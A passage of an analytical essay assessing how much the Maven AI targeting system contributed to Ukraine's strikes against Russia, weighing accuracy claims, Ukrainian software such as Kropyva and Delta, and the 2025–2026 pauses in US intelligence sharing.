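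The claims for 2026 are larger. CSIS describes the 1,000 targets that US forces struck in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran as ten times what was possible before MSS. An anonymous NGA official told Manson that language models had made targeting another five times faster, enough to identify and hit 5,000 targets a day. By Manson's recollection, US forces had struck about 6,000 targets after ten days, so the figure of 5,000 a day seems to describe capacity. She also cautioned that the first day's total was not necessarily due to AI.

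CSIS writes that MSS has improved "dramatically" since the 2023–24 exercises, and NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes Maven's computer vision as highly accurate. Neither cites a test that outsiders could compare with the corps's earlier one. Tech Brew still cited the 60 and 84 percent figures in its coverage of the war with Iran. The models in use by then had undergone at least two more years of development, so those figures are a poor guide to their current accuracy.

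The problem that the Americans met in Ukraine persists. GZERO Media (2026), introducing an interview with Manson in May 2026, reported that algorithms trained in one environment still fail in another, and that operators increasingly click "accept" without seeing why the software has flagged something. To prepare for a war with China, the military began collecting pictures of Chinese ships in 2023. A model trained on them recognised a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But Manson told The Wire China that accuracy is still "not where anyone would want it to be", and that a drop of sea spray can interrupt the tracking on a drone boat with one camera.

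## What effect it had on the battlefield

The strongest claim that Maven changed the war comes from Manson's book. In *Command & Deploy*, David quotes her as writing that Maven, used with HIMARS from the summer of 2022, let the Ukrainians "start hammering deep behind Russian frontlines". They hit large ammunition depots, supply hubs, fuel stores and command posts. David admits that he and other analysts had credited the rockets without realising that an AI targeting system was involved. A year later, upgrades to Maven helped the Ukrainians find dynamic targets, which are targets that move or were not chosen in advance. A Ukrainian army officer told Manson that the impact in those months "was huge".

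### Depots in 2022, launchers in 2023

HIMARS rockets could hit targets up to 50 miles away. According to the Times's takeaways in Deccan Herald, the strikes made Russian casualty rates soar, and Ukraine had the upper hand by December 2022.

Detection software, however, matters least for targets like depots. A large ammunition depot usually stays in one place for days or weeks, beside a road or railway, with lorries coming and going. Analysts can find it in satellite images or by listening to Russian radio, so the models' early trouble with tanks mattered less here. MSS may have helped more as a map, by letting officers see images and intercepts together and work through more sites in a day.

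Dynamic targets are a harder test because their locations soon go out of date. David mentions mobile missile launchers, which can fire and drive off, the radars of Russia's S-300 and S-400 air defence systems, and Zoopark radars, which trace incoming shells back to the gun that fired them. The Spectator's *Accelerating the ‘kill chain’* (2026), another review of Manson's book, mentions a Russian missile launcher that the Ukrainians destroyed 18 minutes after someone spotted it. In the spring of 2022, American intelligence alone took at least 30 minutes to reach Ukraine, so the whole process had become much faster, at least in this case. One strike doesn't show what was typical, and a reviewer is likely to pick the most dramatic example in a book.

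Unlike launchers, radars transmit radio signals, so an aircraft that collects those signals can find a radar without taking a picture. US and allied aircraft collecting signals near Ukraine's borders may therefore have supplied Maven with the locations of some of the radars it helped to find.

The timing of the officer's remark is also awkward, because a year after the summer of 2022, Ukraine's big counteroffensive was failing. He could still be right, since destroying radars and launchers protects Ukrainian guns and aircraft even if the infantry cannot advance. But he would then be describing damage to certain kinds of Russian equipment, a smaller claim than that Maven turned the war. The XVIII Airborne Corps had also gone home by then, and it is unclear which American staff were using the upgraded system.

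### The Crimea campaign of 2024

The American role is unusually well documented for Operation Lunar Hail, the campaign against Crimea that US and Ukrainian officers planned in Wiesbaden in January 2024. The Ukrainians used coalition-supplied long-range missiles together with their own drones, under close American and British oversight.

Deccan Herald reports that the campaign largely succeeded in forcing the Russians to move equipment, facilities and forces from Crimea back to the Russian mainland. This is good evidence that the campaign had an effect, because an army does not give up convenient bases unless staying there has become too dangerous. Counts of hits are less reliable because either side can exaggerate them.

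The Times does not mention Maven in its account of Lunar Hail. Staff in Wiesbaden may well have been using it, since the contract the Pentagon signed four months later covered European Command. But this campaign probably needed Maven less than a hunt for mobile launchers would have, because Russia had held Crimea for a decade, many of its bases there were well known, and the planners had time to study them. Lunar Hail shows that American targeting support, combined with the right weapons, could change what Russia did, but it provides little evidence of Maven's effect.

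### Rockets, advice and Ukrainian software

The order of events in 2022 helps to separate the effect of the target locations from that of the rockets. The corps was frequently passing locations to Ukraine by May, but the deep strikes began only when HIMARS arrived that summer. This suggests that until then Ukraine's main shortage was of accurate weapons that could reach the depots. There is no similar way to isolate the effect of the rockets, because Task Force Dragon's oversight left no long period in the war's first year when Ukraine fired them without American help.

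Besides detecting vehicles, the Americans helped Ukraine with planning and air defence. Ukraine had been reluctant to share its operational plans, fearing they would expose its weaknesses and discourage Washington. In the summer of 2022 it shared its plan for the counteroffensive in the north-east, and the Americans responded with advice and detailed data on Russian vulnerabilities. Jones, who describes this exchange from press reports, adds that American intelligence helped Ukraine disperse its air defences and shoot down Russian planes. That help may have mattered as much as any list of targets, because it made the air harder for Russia to control.

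Ukraine also had its own targeting software, some of it older than Maven. CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* describes Kropyva, which the volunteer group Army SOS developed in 2014. A soldier enters the enemy's coordinates on a tablet or phone, and the program calculates the aim and sends the data to the nearest available battery. Between 90 and 95 percent of Ukrainian artillery units use it, and it can cut the time between an order and a strike to as little as a tenth. GIS Arta, a similar system, is better known abroad as "Uber for artillery", but Ukrainian officers told CSIS that Kropyva is more widely used and has had more impact.

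Ukraine's closest equivalent to MSS is Delta, a battlefield map that volunteers started in 2016 and handed to the defence ministry in 2023. It combines information from drones, satellites, fixed cameras, scouts, allies, and people in occupied areas who report what they see through chatbots.

Suppose the Americans send the location of a Russian gun. A Ukrainian officer puts it on Delta, a drone crew confirms the gun is still there, and Kropyva passes the coordinates to a battery that destroys it. American intelligence, the drone crew and two Ukrainian programs have all contributed, and the strike would be slower or impossible without some of them. It would be wrong to count the strike as a success for Maven, even if a computer-vision model had made the first detection.

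CSIS notes that the volunteers built these early systems without AI, so Ukraine's faster strikes do not by themselves show that AI was responsible. Ukraine also uses Palantir's analytical tools directly, so praise for Palantir is not necessarily about MSS.

Ukraine's "shadow" Maven could find some of the same targets. Instagram photographs taken by Russian soldiers or by Ukrainians nearby often showed dug-in positions or camouflaged rocket launchers. Sanger writes in the Australian Financial Review extract that this information helped Ukraine target Russia's artillery. By November 2022, according to Jones, Ukraine's own intelligence was good enough for its commanders to act more independently of the Americans. Ukraine probably depended less on target locations from the Americans in 2023, when the upgraded Maven was helping to find launchers, than when HIMARS first arrived.

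### Where better targeting was not enough

Sanger called Maven's results in Ukraine "mixed" in 2024. Generals could see Russian movements and communications in a single picture, and algorithms predicted where troops were heading and where attacks might come. But the picture never reached soldiers in the trenches, so it was most useful for strikes planned by headquarters and much less useful to a platoon that needed to know what was behind the next tree line.

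Russian jamming disrupted the kill chain after targets had been found. Sanger writes that Russia barely used its electronic warfare equipment in the first year of the war. It then learned to interfere with the guidance of HIMARS rockets and sometimes sent them off course. Better intelligence cannot fix this, because a jammed rocket can miss even when its coordinates are right. The Russians could also move their forces away, as they did in Crimea, though this made those forces harder to use.

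Russian forces adapted faster as the war went on. Executives in Ukraine's defence industry told CSIS that Russian forces had once needed a month or more to respond to a Ukrainian innovation, but might now need only two or three days. The executives were talking about Ukrainian technology in general, but a model trained to recognise Russian launchers is also vulnerable to adaptation, because a crew can cover its launcher with something new.

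Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive failed despite American support. The allies had held war games in Wiesbaden and agreed on a main attack towards the southern city of Melitopol, to cut Russia's supply lines. General Valery Zaluzhny, the head of Ukraine's armed forces, backed the plan, but his subordinate and rival, Oleksandr Syrskyi, wanted to attack the Russians in the eastern city of Bakhmut. President Volodymyr Zelensky sided with Syrskyi and divided the troops and ammunition between two main fronts. The Ukrainians never retook Bakhmut, and the offensive ended within months.

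Entous, whose reporting the takeaways in Deccan Herald summarise, mainly blames these decisions rather than the intelligence. That is plausible, but it is also convenient for the officers in Wiesbaden who had helped to write the original plan, and nobody can know whether that plan would have worked. Sanger puts more weight on supplies, writing that Ukraine's ability to repel the invasion arguably depends more on basic weapons and ammunition, especially artillery shells, than on new technology. In either case, the Ukrainians did not break through the Russian lines, even though they knew where many of the Russian forces were.

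The Spectator's reviewer doubts that faster targeting produces a faster war. He argues that drones and AI-driven targeting prevent armies from manoeuvring in Ukraine, resulting in "not blitzkrieg but stalemate". If he is right, good targeting helps a defender more than an attacker. It would have helped Ukraine stop Russian advances, while Russia's own drones and targeting made it harder for Ukraine to retake land. However, the reviewer does not separate the effect of AI from that of cheap drones with human pilots, which might be enough to explain the stalemate.

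### When the US stopped sharing

The US briefly cut off intelligence to Ukraine in March 2025, during a diplomatic confrontation with Kyiv (Euronews, *Could the US cut Ukraine off from vital military intelligence again?*, 2026). That month Russian troops retook most of the land Ukraine still held in Russia's Kursk region. The pause may have contributed, but the Russians had already been regaining ground there for months, with North Korean help. Ukraine could also keep using the locations it already had, at least for targets that did not move, so a short pause would understate how much it depended on US intelligence.

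The pause is an even weaker test of Maven because it affected American intelligence as a whole. Testing the software would require a period when the Americans kept sending target locations but had to find them without Maven, and nobody has reported such a period.

US intelligence sharing was interrupted again in October 2026. Two months earlier, according to Livingstone's *‘Everybody loves a winner’* (2026), it had "rebounded to full strength" while Ukraine's long-range strikes were damaging Russia's oil industry. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *США передають Україні розвіддані для ударів по Росії* (2026), which relays reporting by The Atlantic, says Ukraine was using American intelligence to plan strikes on Russian military sites and energy infrastructure.

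On 13 October Zelensky told the American broadcaster PBS that Washington had threatened to stop sharing intelligence unless Ukraine stopped hitting Russian refineries (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Zelenskyy confirms Washington threatened to halt intelligence sharing*, 2026). The next day, Ukrainian officials said that the US appeared to have stopped sharing some key intelligence (Livingstone, *Ukrainian officials blame Pentagon for withholding life-saving intel from Kyiv*, 2026). President Trump said that sharing was continuing, but Zelensky complained that Ukraine had received no warning before a new wave of Russian attacks (Raufoglu, *Uncertainty Over US Intelligence To Ukraine As Russia Pounds Kyiv*).

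Zelensky described a change in missile warnings. Ukraine relies on the US to detect the fast ballistic missiles Russia fires at its cities, and he said it had received no such intelligence for three days. On 18 October he announced that sharing had been "de-blocked", according to Reuters' *US resumes intelligence-sharing with Ukraine after pause, Zelenskiy says* (2026). Another warning failed to arrive the following night, but on 20 October he said the system was working again. Detecting a missile launch is a different task from searching satellite images for parked vehicles, so these gaps are not evidence of how much Ukraine needs Maven.

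Even a drop in Ukrainian strikes that week would have been hard to interpret, because Kyiv also reported restrictions on Starlink, the satellite internet service its troops rely on for battlefield communications. The Trump administration denied causing any slowdown, according to CNA's *Zelenskyy tells NBC 'thankful' US has unblocked intelligence sharing* (2026).

As of 24 October, the CIA was still sharing intelligence, including warnings of missiles and drones. The New Voice of Ukraine's *CIA continues sharing intelligence with Ukraine despite tensions between Trump and Zelenskyy* (2026), which also relays reporting from The Atlantic, cites a senior officer who said working with US intelligence had significantly improved Ukraine's ability to strike Russian targets. An intelligence officer from a Baltic country said CIA operations had become "much more aggressive" than under President Biden.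 Washington had not officially stopped sharing, but Trump could order a halt at any time. People familiar with CIA director John Ratcliffe's work thought he was unlikely to try to change the president's mind.
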